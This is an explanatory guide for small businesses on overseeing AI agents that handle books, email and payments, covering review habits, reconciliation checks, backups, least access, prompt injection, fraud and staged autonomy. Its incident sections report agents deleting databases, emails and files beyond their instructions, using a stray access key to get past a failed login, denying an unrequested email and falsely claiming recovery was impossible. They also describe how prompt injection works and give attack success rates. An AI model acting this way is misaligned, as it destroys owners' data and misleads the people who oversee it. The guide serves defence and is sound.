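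*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to office work. In it, 813 managers in finance and human resources had 20 minutes to review up to five budgets or job descriptions with planted errors. One group was told that an AI tool had drafted the documents, another that an "AI employee" named ALEX-3 had, and a third that a human employee named Alex had. Each manager's score combined the share of errors she caught with the share of her objections that were justified, and a perfect score was 1. Managers in the AI tool group averaged 0.48.

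On average, managers' scores showed no clear difference based on who they thought had written the draft. People who review badly may do so whether the draft comes from a machine or a colleague, and not every missed error is automation bias. However, among managers whose companies already list AI agents on their organisation charts, those who believed an AI employee had written the draft scored 0.07 lower than those who believed it came from a tool. This subgroup was only about a quarter of the managers, and Wiles and colleagues mark their paper as preliminary. A small firm can still act on the result for free by calling its agent "the quoting tool" instead of "Alex".

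### Better approval requests

People seem to take more care over a decision they can understand as a whole. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed, compared with 3% of its single commands. Some of those rejections were surely changes of mind rather than caught mistakes. But a plumbing firm's owner can find something to disagree with in a plan to quote for a new heater, two fittings and eight hours of labour, and can't in a request to update record 4417.

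*Show me the evidence* (2026) describes two broad ways to discourage over-reliance. One is to get people to consider the evidence for themselves, and the other is to show them how reliable the system is, for instance with a confidence score. For a supplier's bill, the first would mean showing the bill beside the amount the agent read from it.

A stricter version, known as cognitive forcing, makes reviewers think before they can accept the agent's work. The software might hide the agent's proposed account until the bookkeeper has picked one. This takes time on every item, and *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* notes that compulsory checks can become a formality or make people hold more firmly to a wrong first guess. Choosing reviewers by temperament may not help either. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested such methods on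 AI-assisted writing and found that people who scored higher on a measure of open-minded thinking judged the AI's work less accurately.

### Checks that depend less on attention

Bookkeepers developed checks for catching tired people's mistakes long before AI, and most of these checks also work on an agent's mistakes. They involve comparing figures that should match, rather than judging whether the work looks right.

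| Check | Errors it can reveal | Errors it misses | Can a one-person office run it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control total | A missing, repeated or misread bill | Wrong accounts, and errors that cancel out | Yes |
| Bank reconciliation | Payments in only one of the two records | Wrong accounts, and wrong amounts that the firm actually paid | Yes |
| Supplier statement | A bill paid twice or in the wrong amount | Wrong accounts | Yes, for the main suppliers |
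| Second reader | Wrong accounts and poor judgement | Anything both readers misunderstand | Only with outside help |
| Planted errors | A reviewer who has stopped looking | The agent's own errors, except by estimate | In part |

A control total is a sum that a person works out from the original documents before the agent handles them. Suppose the plumbing firm has 23 supplier bills. The owner adds them up and writes down the total, $11,460, and the number of bills. After the agent enters them, the ledger shows 23 bills totaling $11,820. She can see from the $360 difference that something is wrong before any money leaves the bank. Swapping two digits changes a number by a multiple of nine, and 360 is a multiple of nine, so she looks for a swap and finds that the agent read $1,480 as $1,840.

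The bank reconciliation would have missed that error if the agent had also made the payment, but the supplier's monthly statement would show that the firm had paid $360 too much. The reconciliation is still worth doing, as long as the owner downloads the statement from the bank herself and the agent cannot alter it. In all three checks, the owner has to investigate any difference herself.

None of these comparisons can reveal a payment recorded in the wrong account. That takes a second reader, who should choose an account from the receipt without seeing what the agent or the first reader chose, because she may just agree with them. Adding readers also doesn't solve inattention. If two people each caught 13.6% of dangerous requests, as Anthropic's testers did, and their lapses were independent, together they would catch about 25% (1 − 0.864²).

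Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and auditing anyone with a long unbroken run of approvals. The two partners of the bookkeeping practice could each re-code a sample of the other's clients. A sole bookkeeper has nobody to rotate with, but she could pay another practitioner to re-code a sample each quarter, or count her own approvals and recheck them after a month without a correction. She will be tempted to skip the outside review to save money. In the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, 98% of the managers in the AI tool group asked for another review when it was free, compared with 45% when an unnecessary request carried a penalty.

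A firm can test its reviewer by planting errors, as in both experiments. For example, one partner might copy the month's transactions, change 10 of them to the wrong account, and keep a list. If the other partner reviews the copy and finds 6 of the 10, she catches about 60% of errors. If she also finds 9 genuine errors, there were probably about 15 in total (9 / 0.6), and about 6 remain in the books. This estimate holds only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. Obvious errors, such as "fuel" coded as "wages", would overstate her catch rate.

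Someone who works alone would remember the errors she planted, so she could have a spreadsheet change the account on a few random rows of a copy and keep the list of changes on a hidden sheet until she has finished checking. Random changes are often absurd and easy to spot, so a good result proves little. But if she misses half of them, she can't rely on her review to protect the books.

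## What can go wrong when an agent can reach records, email and money?

Ellen Choi, who runs an accounting consultancy, used an agent to monitor sales of her firm's online courses. The agent mistook one customer's unusual pattern of genuine purchases for duplicate payments and recommended refunding thousands of dollars. According to Accounting Today's *Rogue agents*, the agent had read-only access, so Choi only had to reject the recommendation. If it had been able to issue refunds, it could have sent the money back before she knew about it.

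The damage from an agent's mistake depends on what its login allows. An agent with wide access can delete records, do more than it was asked, follow an outsider's instructions or send a client's data to the wrong place, even if its bookkeeping is usually good.

### Deleted and damaged records

Agents tend to delete things while tidying or repairing something else. PocketOS is a small company whose software runs bookings for car rental firms. In April 2026, its programming agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work on a test copy of the system when a login failed. The founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete, in nine seconds, the storage that held the live database.

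Crane had created the key to manage web addresses and didn't know that it could also delete data. He blames the hosting company, Railway, for not offering keys with narrower permissions. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies that such keys existed but concedes that the right choice wasn't obvious.

Railway kept the routine backups in the same storage as the data, so they disappeared too, and the newest copy Crane could use was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild those bookings from card payments, calendars and emails. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Railway recovered the data that weekend because it also kept disaster backups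 at another site. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that deletions made this way could be undone for 48 hours.

An earlier case shows why an owner shouldn't rely on the agent to assess the damage. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software businesses, was trying out Replit's coding agent. By his account, it deleted a live database during a freeze on all changes. The database held records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). The agent also claimed that recovery was impossible (SFist, 2025). But Replit's instructions described a rollback feature (The Stack), and Lemkin got his data back when he tried it (Vanlightly).

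Desktop agents can also delete ordinary files. In February 2026, the investor Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, to organise his wife's desktop. He reported that it deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos. The files were not in the trash, and dev.ua reports that iCloud, Apple's storage service, had already copied the deletion. Apple's support staff helped him recover the photos, according to the AI Incident Database. A service that syncs files between devices also syncs mistakes such as deletions, so an owner shouldn't count it as a backup.

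An agent can also damage books without deleting anything. *The Books Only Appeared to Be Overstated by $527k*, from the accountants' newsletter The CAS Cache, describes an entrepreneur who let an agent work freely in his QuickBooks file. The agent apparently failed to match customers' payments to their invoices, so it created new transactions and coded them to "Ask My Accountant". Other transactions were missing, but the audit log showed no deletions, and the accountant who checked it guessed that the agent had never entered them. The entrepreneur couldn't afford the clean-up.

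The safeguard for all of these cases is a tested backup that the agent can't access. The plumbing firm's owner could set one up as follows.

- Every Friday, she exports the ledger, customer list, price book and calendar to a drive that she then unplugs. A separate cloud account also works if its password isn't saved on any computer the agent uses.
- She keeps several dated copies, because she may not notice damaged books for months. If she kept only the latest copy, it might contain the same damage.
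- Once a quarter, she opens a copy on another computer and compares the number of customers and the account balances with the live records. She also asks the software company how she would load the data back in, since some programs can export a file that they cannot restore from.

With weekly copies, the bookkeeping practice would lose at most a week of the shop's entries, or about 90 transactions. Re-entering them would take a tedious day, whereas losing three months of entries would mean re-entering 1,200.

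Individual files need protection too. Kacee Johnson, who heads a foundation for AI in accounting, told Accounting Today that Claude Cowork repeatedly overwrote her edits with its own earlier version of a file. Permanent instructions in the settings didn't stop it. She now saves her version under another name or somewhere else, or asks the agent to put its suggestions in the chat.

### Actions nobody asked for

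Summer Yue works on AI alignment at Meta, which means making AI systems do what people intend. She asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she agreed. It worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. When she connected her main inbox, it deleted more than 200 emails, according to TechBriefly (2026). She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

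*Incident 1542* in the AI Incident Database explains that the agent had lost her instruction to wait. A language model can work from only a limited amount of text at once, so the software around it shortens the older parts of a long run. Her real inbox was much larger than the test one, and the shortening removed her instruction. A trial on a small sample can therefore miss a failure that appears only with the full workload.

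A model can fail to follow an instruction to ask first, whereas another program enforces its permissions. Although Cursor's instructions at PocketOS prohibited destructive commands unless the user requested them, the deletion went through because the key allowed it. If Yue's email program had let OpenClaw read email but not delete it, OpenClaw could not have deleted any, even after forgetting the instruction.

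OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures how much it helps to give models a written policy on when to ask the user for confirmation. The company tested its models with and without the policy in simulated offices with email, messaging and sales programs.

| Share of tests with this outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
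|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data disclosed without permission | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

OpenAI deliberately made the tasks ambiguous, so an office would see lower rates. The policy prevented most of the older model's unauthorised transactions but made less difference to the newer one. Even with the best combination, unauthorised transactions occurred in 4.3% of tests. That rate is too high for a firm to give an agent free use of its bank account.

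OpenAI also tested what agents do when they meet a barrier, such as a message that denies them access. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. The stakes in these tests were mostly low, but the deletion at PocketOS began with a similar barrier, a failed login. An owner shouldn't leave passwords or access keys in files that the agent can open, because the agent may use a key meant for another job to get around a barrier.

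The largest incidents of 2026 came from tests and training at AI laboratories, not from office software. OpenAI traces its agents' July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to difficult hacking problems in an evaluation. Thomson Reuters describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three cases in which a model got into a real organisation's systems after its testers had told it that it had no internet access. These incidents show that capable agents can exceed their scope, but they don't measure how often a bookkeeping agent will do so.

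Four safeguards limit what an agent can do unasked.

The owner gives the agent **a separate login** to each program, as she would a new employee, and connects it through that account. Anthropic promises that Claude sees only what the connected account can see, which becomes a useful limit once the account is no longer the owner's. *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), from ICAEW, the institute of chartered accountants in England and Wales, makes a similar comparison with staff. In it, ICAEW's head of data analytics recommends access controls and segregation of duties for agents, but says the controls shouldn't simply copy those for staff, because agents work differently.

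**Least access** means giving an agent only the data and powers its task needs, starting with read-only access. An agent that chases invoices needs customers' names, addresses and balances, but not payroll. Owners should check the starting settings, since vendors differ. Intuit's experimental QuickBooks connector for agents can create and change records unless somebody switches those powers off, according to AuditFriendly's *Can an AI agent connect to QuickBooks Online?*. Anthropic's *Claude for small business* says that connections Claude builds to other systems start as read-only and that changes wait for approval.

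The owner should read the activity log in the accounting or email program and not rely on the agent's own report. Accounting Today reports that Aaron Harris, the technology chief at the accounting software company Sage, built an experimental agent that emailed a seller to reschedule a delivery without asking him, then denied it when he questioned it. His outbox could show whether the agent had sent the email. If the agent has its own login, the log also shows which changes the agent made and which the owner made, so ten minutes a week is enough to look for deletions, new suppliers and emails to unfamiliar addresses.

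**The owner should practise disconnecting the agent.** Anthropic lets users disconnect a tool in Claude's settings. The owner should also know how to block the agent's account from within each program, in case the agent's own software doesn't respond. To practise, she can give the agent a long, harmless task, such as listing old invoices, then cut it off using only her phone and check that it has stopped. She should keep the steps and the bank's telephone number on a card in the van. Disconnecting would have saved many of Yue's emails, but nobody could have done it within the nine seconds at PocketOS, so the owner still needs the backup.

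### Instructions hidden in the mail

Prompt injection is text in an email, document or web page that an agent mistakes for an instruction. It works because a language model receives both the owner's request and the contents of a supplier's email as text, with no reliable barrier between them. An agent may carry out an odd instruction in the middle of an invoice, where a person would wonder who wrote it. The text can be invisible to a person reading the page. It can make the agent do only what the agent's access permits.

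TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* distinguishes direct injection, in which the user tries to override the system's rules, from indirect injection, in which the instruction comes in material the agent reads. Indirect injection is the main worry for a small firm because strangers can email it. Anthropic notes that browser agents have more ways to act on a hidden instruction because they can open pages, fill in forms and download files.

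Researchers have shown that prompt injection works on office products. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let an attacker extract data without the user doing anything. Willison (2026) describes how a security company demonstrated in January 2026 that injected text could make Claude Cowork hand over files it had access to. Small firms can buy both products, though neither account reports a loss at such a firm.

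Most of the published attack success rates come from tests by Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. These rates are the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

| Model | Chance of success within 15 attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | The Decoder |
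| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | iAfrica |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | iAfrica |

The two Claude figures come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, which adds that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. The last two rows come from a tracker that Gray Swan says it funds and controls itself, described in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The tests were run at different times and may have used different attacks, so the difference between 2.0% and 2.3% isn't meaningful, though the difference between 2% and 94% is. Nemotron is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download and run it. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that open-weight models were generally more vulnerable.

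OpenAI's own automated attacks succeeded less often, in 0.21% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra. Even at that rate, an attacker who sent the same email to 10,000 firms using the model would succeed at about 21 of them. According to Cross, 2.87% of indirect attacks succeeded against GPT-6 Sol, a related model, which is nearly 14 times Astra's rate if the tests were the same. An owner therefore has reason to ask which model her product uses, although she may not find a published rate for it. When VentureBeat compared developers' safety documents for an earlier set of models, it found no injection results for Google's.

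A particular firm's chance of losing data or money also depends on who attacks it and what its agent can reach, so these percentages don't measure that chance. The percentages have fallen quickly, but OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

An owner can't filter out hidden instructions herself, but she can make them harmless by limiting what each agent can do. Willison calls it the "lethal trifecta" when an agent can see private data, read text from outsiders and send information out. Removing any one of these abilities blocks the theft of data. The bookkeeping practice could let one agent read the suppliers' mailbox and save bills to a folder, without permission to send email or open client files. A second agent could enter the bills in the ledger without access to email. A hidden instruction in a bill might still reach the second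 agent, so that agent shouldn't be able to send anything out or make payments.

### Client data in the wrong place

Misdirected emails caused 27% of data incidents under GDPR, the European privacy law, in one year, according to a report described in TechRadar's *Watch those typos*. An agent can also email the wrong person, for example when two clients are called Harris, or attach a whole folder when the client asked for one statement. It can also include one client's figures in a helpful answer to another, and a partner will miss the error unless she knows both sets of books.

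The accounting firm Schellman was testing an agent for internal work with access to more information than it needed, and the agent began to bring in material irrelevant to its task. Schellman's chief executive, Avani Desai, told Accounting Today that the firm then narrowed the agent's access, gave it more specific instructions and added human review where the output could have consequences.

Better instructions alone may not be enough. In OpenAI's office tests, GPT-6 Astra disclosed data without permission slightly more often with the confirmation policy (4.5%) than without it (4.3%), a difference that is probably chance. The practice would do better to make the mistake impossible where it can:

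- The agent works on one client at a time, through a login that opens only that client's folder.
- The email program takes the recipient's address from the client record, so the model never types or chooses one.
- Emails with attachments stay in the drafts folder until a partner has opened the attachment and read the address.
- Large files go out as links that only a named person can open. A partner can cancel a link sent to the wrong Harris, but not an attachment.

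Data can also go to the wrong service. An employee may paste a client's payroll into a free chatbot because it is quicker than asking for access to the firm's tool. The type of account matters too. Anthropic says that by default it doesn't train its models on business data from Team and Enterprise plans. It recommends the Pro plan for a one-person business but doesn't say the same about Pro on that page. A sole bookkeeper should check the training setting before connecting a client's books.

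A firm may have to notify clients or a regulator after a leak. The Woodard Report, which covers the accounting trade, advises firms to decide in advance whom to call and how to disclose an agent's unauthorised use of client data.

### A supplier's new bank details

In business email compromise, criminals pose as someone the firm already deals with. The Journal of Accountancy explains that these attacks exploit the trust between accountants and their clients. An agent that prepares payments gives the criminals another way to attack the firm, whether or not their email contains a hidden instruction.

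Suppose the bookkeeping practice pays the shop's suppliers, and the shop owes its wholesaler $6,200. A thief breaks into the wholesaler's email account and uses it to tell the practice that the wholesaler has changed banks. Checking the sender's address would not expose the fraud, because the address is genuine.

The bill, the supplier's name and the amount are all genuine, but the account number is wrong. A partner who approves "Wholesaler, $6,200" after a glance at the bill would let the payment through, and the control total and bank reconciliation would both match. The practice needs safeguards that apply to the account number.

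1. **The agent reads the email.** Its login can read supplier records but cannot change bank details, so it can only pass on the request. Any payment still goes to the old account, which is the right one. Least access has stopped the theft.
2. **Suppose the login does allow the change.** The practice has a rule that nobody pays a changed account until a partner has confirmed it by telephone. She takes the number from a bill at least a year old, because the thief may answer the number in the email. The wholesaler tells her that it hasn't changed banks, and she cancels the payment.
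3. **Suppose the agent changes the record without mentioning it.** Nobody knows that there is a call to make. Before each payment run, however, a partner searches the accounting program's activity log for changes to bank details. She finds one from Tuesday, under the agent's login, and picks up the telephone.
4. **Suppose she skips the log.** The payment reaches the bank, which has never paid this account for the shop. The practice has set up the shop's online banking so that a partner must approve every new payee in the bank's own app, where the agent has no login. She compares the account number with the one on the last payment to the wholesaler and sees that they differ.
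5. **Suppose she approves the payee anyway.** The bank limits payments prepared through the agent's account to $2,500 each and $5,000 a day. It refuses the $6,200 payment. A thief who had asked for $2,400 would have got it, so the limit restricts the loss and can't be the only protection.

The practice has to set the limits at the bank, because an agent that can edit its own instructions or the accounting program's settings could raise any limits kept only there. Business accounts differ in what they offer, and the practice may have to ask for separate limits for each user.

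If the payment goes through despite all this, the practice might not learn of the theft until the wholesaler's next statement shows the bill as unpaid. The partner should telephone the bank as soon as she finds out, since the bank has a better chance of recovering money that the thief hasn't yet moved. She should then disconnect the agent and search the log for other changed accounts.

The plumbing firm has no second partner to approve a payee, and its owner may read the request while she is working. The simplest limit is to not let her agent send any money. It can enter the bill and prepare the payment, and she can make the transfer herself in the bank's app that evening, after calling any supplier whose account number has changed.

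## How much should an owner let an agent do alone, and when?

The owner of the plumbing firm makes every bank transfer herself, but she doesn't need to approve every reminder and confirmed visit. Staged trust means letting an agent do more without approval, one step at a time, as evidence of its reliability accumulates. People often give an agent more freedom because they have grown used to it instead. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, new users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Their confidence may have been justified, but several months without a disaster is weak evidence of reliability if nobody counted the mistakes.

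### Five stages

| Stage | Plumbing firm | Bookkeeping practice |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read and report | Lists quotes that have had no reply for a week | Lists card payments without a receipt |
| 2. Draft only | Writes a quote, which the owner sends from her own email | Proposes an account for each payment in a spreadsheet |
| 3. Act after approval of each item | Sends each quote once the owner accepts it | Posts each entry once a partner accepts it |
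| 4. Act alone on routine items, with exception review | Books ordinary visits into free slots and passes everything else to the owner | Posts payments to familiar suppliers and leaves the rest for a partner |
| 5. Act alone within limits, with checks afterwards | Sends up to two reminders per quote, with no discounts, and the owner reads ten of them on Friday | Posts parking and fuel receipts under $50, and a partner re-codes 20 of them at the month-end |

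Draft only and item approval take the owner about the same time, but they give the agent's login different permissions. A draft-only login cannot send a quote, even if somebody changes a setting by mistake. Under item approval, the login can send quotes, and only the approval step stops it from sending one the owner hasn't approved.

Under exception review, the agent completes routine items alone and a person sees only those it flags, so the danger is a mistake it doesn't flag. At the last stage, the agent flags nothing within its limits, and the firm relies on those limits and on checking a sample of finished work. PYMNTS summarises advice from the Harvard Business Review that suits this stage, which is to give the agent one narrow role, a hard spending limit and a person to turn to for anything outside that role or limit.

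Engineers have graded automation in this way for decades. A scale by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) has ten levels, from a computer that offers no help to one that ignores the person altogether. At level 5 the computer acts after the person approves, at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to object before it acts, and at level 7 it acts first and reports afterwards. Level 6 would suit a small firm badly, because a plumber under a sink is likely to miss the deadline, and the computer would then go ahead without her approval.

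Feng, McDonald and Zhang's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) grades agents by the person's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. At the fourth level, the "approver" hears from the agent mainly when it is stuck or about to do something consequential, which is closer to exception review than to approving each item. An owner who sees "level 4" in an advertisement should therefore ask which actions go ahead without her. Neither scale covers how much evidence she needs before moving up.

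### One task at a time

An agent can be good at one task and bad at another, as the audit benchmark showed, and some mistakes do more harm than others. The owner of the plumbing firm can therefore approve each quote, review only the exceptions among bookings and let reminders run within limits. If she set one level of trust for the whole agent, she would have to either approve harmless reminders or let untested quotes go out.

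Some tasks need splitting further. For the bookkeeping practice, "coding" covers both the shop's rent, which is the same every month, and its payments to the builders' merchant, where only the shopkeeper knows what she bought. But the narrower the task, the longer it takes to build up a record. If the plumbing firm divided its 20 monthly quotes into five kinds of job, each kind would have about four a month, and reaching 300 quotes of one kind would take more than six years. A task is worth splitting only where one part is clearly harder or a mistake in it costs much more.

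Ochman (2026), in *What 1,000 small business owners taught us about AI*, reports that owners at Anthropic's workshops liked the idea of treating Claude as a new employee. Ochman runs Anthropic's American small-business arm, so these are a vendor's anecdotes. The comparison fits trust by task, since an owner who trusts an apprentice to drive the van doesn't automatically trust him to price jobs. It fits less well over time, because a software update may change an agent's behavior more abruptly than an apprentice's would change.

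One painting contractor on the tour, Tony Severino, caught Claude basing a bid on a multiple of the floor area instead of the wall measurements. He now asks it to show its work. To train new hires, a 40-person engineering firm has them review every summary Claude writes. They may learn a lot, but Choi and Xie's findings on junior accountants suggest that new hires are poor at catching the software's mistakes.

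### Approval settings in products

When Anthropic launched Claude for Small Business in May 2026, it promised owners that they approve "before anything sends, posts, or pays". In the same announcement, it said that owners can approve the plan first or, "when you're ready, let it run end-to-end". Owners can therefore relax the approval requirement, but Anthropic offers no test of when they are ready. On its later product page, Anthropic says that owners choose how often Claude asks for approval, but they must still submit payroll themselves, and Claude doesn't file anything for them.

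Ramp's agent starts with more autonomy. Ramp's *The end of manual accounting* describes software that posts low-risk spending, such as a $17 Uber ride, to the ledger without human approval. The customer decides whether the agent may code, review, post or do all three. In *New on Ramp*, Charles claims that coding accuracy is above 90% in general and 98% for the recurring, in-policy spending that posts automatically. The gap is plausible because the agent posts alone only where its confidence is highest.

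The 98% is less impressive because Ramp, in a footnote, defines accuracy as the share of transactions marked ready that reached the ledger with no later change. If the Uber ride was private and nobody noticed, the entry counts as accurate, and a customer who never looked at the entries would produce a score of 100%.

Ramp is stricter in the product it sells to accounting firms. According to Accounting Today's *Ramp launches Stack for accounting firms*, the agent presents a plan for approval, asks about anything ambiguous and posts nothing to a client's ledger without explicit human authorisation. Firms can also tell it to run a task end-to-end. This is consistent with the authorisation rule if the run stops before posting, or if one authorisation covers many later entries. A practice should find out which applies before it connects a client's books.

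QuickBooks has a similar ambiguity. Intuit's *Learn about Accounting Agent features* describes a "ready to post" group of transactions, which the owner can review and then post with a single click. If she clicks without opening them, she has approved transactions she never checked. QuickBooks also posts some items without a click, such as matches for paychecks and bills that went through its own payroll and bill-payment services, and marks them with an AUTO or RULE badge. Intuit has promised accountants that the agent will never post anything "without your knowledge", which is weaker than promising never to post without approval. In esomers' thread on the QuickBooks forum, a user complains that transactions which used to wait for review now post by themselves. This is a single, undated complaint, but owners should check their posting settings again after an update.

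Xero, another accounting program, builds in exception review. Its *What's new in Auto Bank Reconciliation* (2026) describes a beta feature that reconciles a bank line only when its confidence is high and leaves the rest to the user. The feature shows whether it reconciled each line using a match, a rule, earlier entries or a prediction, so a bookkeeper can check the predictions first. Users can switch the automation on or off for each bank account. CFOtech Australia reports that Xero aims to reconcile more than 80% of lines automatically, which would leave a partner about 80 of the shop's 400 to do by hand.

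Some Xero users want to automate reconciliation only for the bank lines that their own rules cover. In a thread on the company's ideas forum, *JAX Auto reconcile bank rules only*, they report that the software sometimes ignores their rules or matches a payment to an invoice with quite a different date. These are anecdotes from people with a complaint, but the request is sensible because the users wrote the rules and can predict what they do.

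For the plumbing firm, Jobber comes closest to trust by task. Its call-answering agent has separate switches for scheduling jobs and taking requests, and it asks first wherever a switch is off. Cancelling and rescheduling visits have their own switches. The owner also lists words, such as "emergency", that make the agent transfer the call or text her. Jobber can also draft a quote from each new request and leave it for her to review and send. Jobber's *Quote faster and win more work with new automations* (2025) describes an added alert for high-value drafts, which could remind her to slow down for the quotes where a mistake would cost most.

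Some products act without approval from the start. Once a customer has set up Bookkeep, it posts sales entries to their accounting program without approval by default. The company suggests switching this off while a customer is new or testing, so the customer has to choose to start at a more cautious stage.

Meta's agent, Muse, can suggest an action, but a separate program called Sentinel allows it, blocks it or sends it to the user, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). The user can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time. Meta lets Muse go ahead with lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised, so that users don't approve requests by reflex.

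CNA's *Meta expands Muse AI agent for small businesses* reports a firmer promise that the version of Muse released on 29 September will not publish content, send messages or make purchases without the user's approval. If approval given in advance counts, the promise allows anything from approving each item to letting Muse act alone within limits. The website Hot Air describes an Iowa grocer, Tom Mulholland, who has Muse update the dates on his staff schedule and then makes the final changes himself. He has also connected QuickBooks but not yet used it. He would be safer disconnecting it until he needs it.

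### Trying the agent on finished work

In a parallel run, the agent and people do the same work, and somebody compares the results before the firm uses the agent's. The fastest kind uses work that is already finished. In Bloomberg Government's *Here's How Accountants Can Evolve as AI Redefines the Profession* (2025), Ralph Carnicer recommends that accountants run tax returns they have already prepared through a new tool and compare the two versions. He works for Filed, which sells such a tool. He says some accountants found their own errors this way and others found the AI's.

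The bookkeeping practice could run the trial on one month of the shop's transactions.

1. The partners choose a month that the shop's accountant has since corrected, because uncorrected books make a poor answer key.
2. They give the agent a copy of the books as they stood before that month. In the live ledger, it could look up the answers.
3. The agent proposes an account for all 400 transactions and posts nothing.
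4. One partner examines every difference with the receipt in front of her, and doesn't assume that either version is right.
5. She counts the agent's errors, notes what each would have cost, and saves the whole set for later trials.

Suppose the two versions differ on 20 transactions. The agent was wrong on 11, the original books were wrong on 5, and the other 4 are a matter of opinion. The agent's error rate is then at least 2.75%. It may be higher, because the comparison misses any mistake that appears in both versions. For example, if the bookkeeper and the agent both wrongly coded the shopkeeper's bathroom tiles as repairs, the two versions would agree.

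An agent tested on past tax returns has to apply the rules of the year in question, or a changed allowance will look like an error. A test quote is best checked against what the job actually cost. If the owner quoted eight hours for a heater and it took ten, an agent that also estimates eight repeats her mistake. Old enquiries also leave out what she noticed on the site visit, so she has to give the agent her notes.

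Phone calls are harder to replay as tests, because a recorded caller can't answer a new question from the agent. Jobber lets an owner restrict its call-answering agent to chosen phone numbers, so friends can test it with strong accents and awkward requests before customers call.

### How many clean items are enough?

Suppose the agent drafts 30 quotes and the owner finds no errors. If one quote in ten contained an error, 30 clean quotes in a row would happen only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰), so she can reasonably rule out an error rate that high. She can't rule out a rate of one in twenty, because an agent with that rate would still produce 30 clean quotes about 21% of the time.

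The rule of three turns this into a quick estimate. After *n* checked items with no error, the error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. The 3 comes from asking which error rate *p* would give a clean run only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For a small *p*, the left side is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, and e⁻³ is about 0.05, so *np* is about 3. Thirty clean quotes therefore show only that the error rate is below 10%. To show that it is below 1%, the owner needs 300 clean quotes, which takes 15 months at 20 a month.

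Testing the agent on old quotes could shorten the wait. If the firm has kept 300 past enquiries with the owner's site notes, the agent can redraft the quotes in a day or so. Checking them at three minutes each would take her 15 hours, which is a lot of evening work, and old jobs at old prices are only a rough guide to next month's.

The bookkeeping practice has the opposite problem. It handles 300 transactions in about three weeks, but an agent that codes 98% of them correctly would almost never get through 300 without an error. The partners therefore need a version of the rule that allows for errors. They divide the number in the second column by the number of items checked.

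| Errors found | Divide this by the number checked | Upper limit after 100 items | Upper limit after 300 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 4.7 | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 6.3 | 6.3% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 7.8 | 7.8% | 2.6% |

For eight errors the number is 14.4, so a month with 8 errors in 400 transactions shows a rate below about 3.6%.

All these limits assume that the person checking finds every error. If the plumbing firm's owner catches only four in five errors, 30 quotes with no error found show an error rate below 12.5% (10% / 0.8). If she approves quotes without reading them, the clean record is no evidence of the agent's accuracy. Under exception review, the checker also has to sample at random from the items the agent did not flag, because nobody otherwise looks at those.

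### When a check is worth its cost

Even a fairly high error rate may not justify checking if the mistakes are cheap. A check pays for itself when

chance of an error × loss from the error × share of errors caught > cost of the check

Here are two cases with invented figures. The owner of the plumbing firm values her time at $90 an hour and reads a quote in three minutes. The bookkeeper's time costs $60 an hour, and she checks a receipt in 30 seconds.

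| | Quote | Parking receipt |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error | 3% | 2% |
| Loss if nobody catches it | $800 | $5 |
| Share of errors that a check catches | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Average saving from a check | $19 | 8 cents |
| Cost of the check | $4.50 | 50 cents |

The owner should read every quote, and the bookkeeper should accept the parking receipts without checking them. Neither recommendation depends much on the exact figures. Even if errors in quotes were half as likely, checking a quote would still save $9.60, more than twice what the check costs.

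The same formula gives the error rate below which checking stops being worthwhile. For the quote, that rate is 0.7% ($4.50 / ($800 × 0.8)). By the rule of three, the owner would need about 427 clean quotes, or 21 months of quotes, to show that the agent's error rate is lower. For the parking receipt, the rate is 12.5%, and 24 clean receipts are enough. In a firm this size, quotes will probably stay at item approval for good, while small receipts can move up within weeks.

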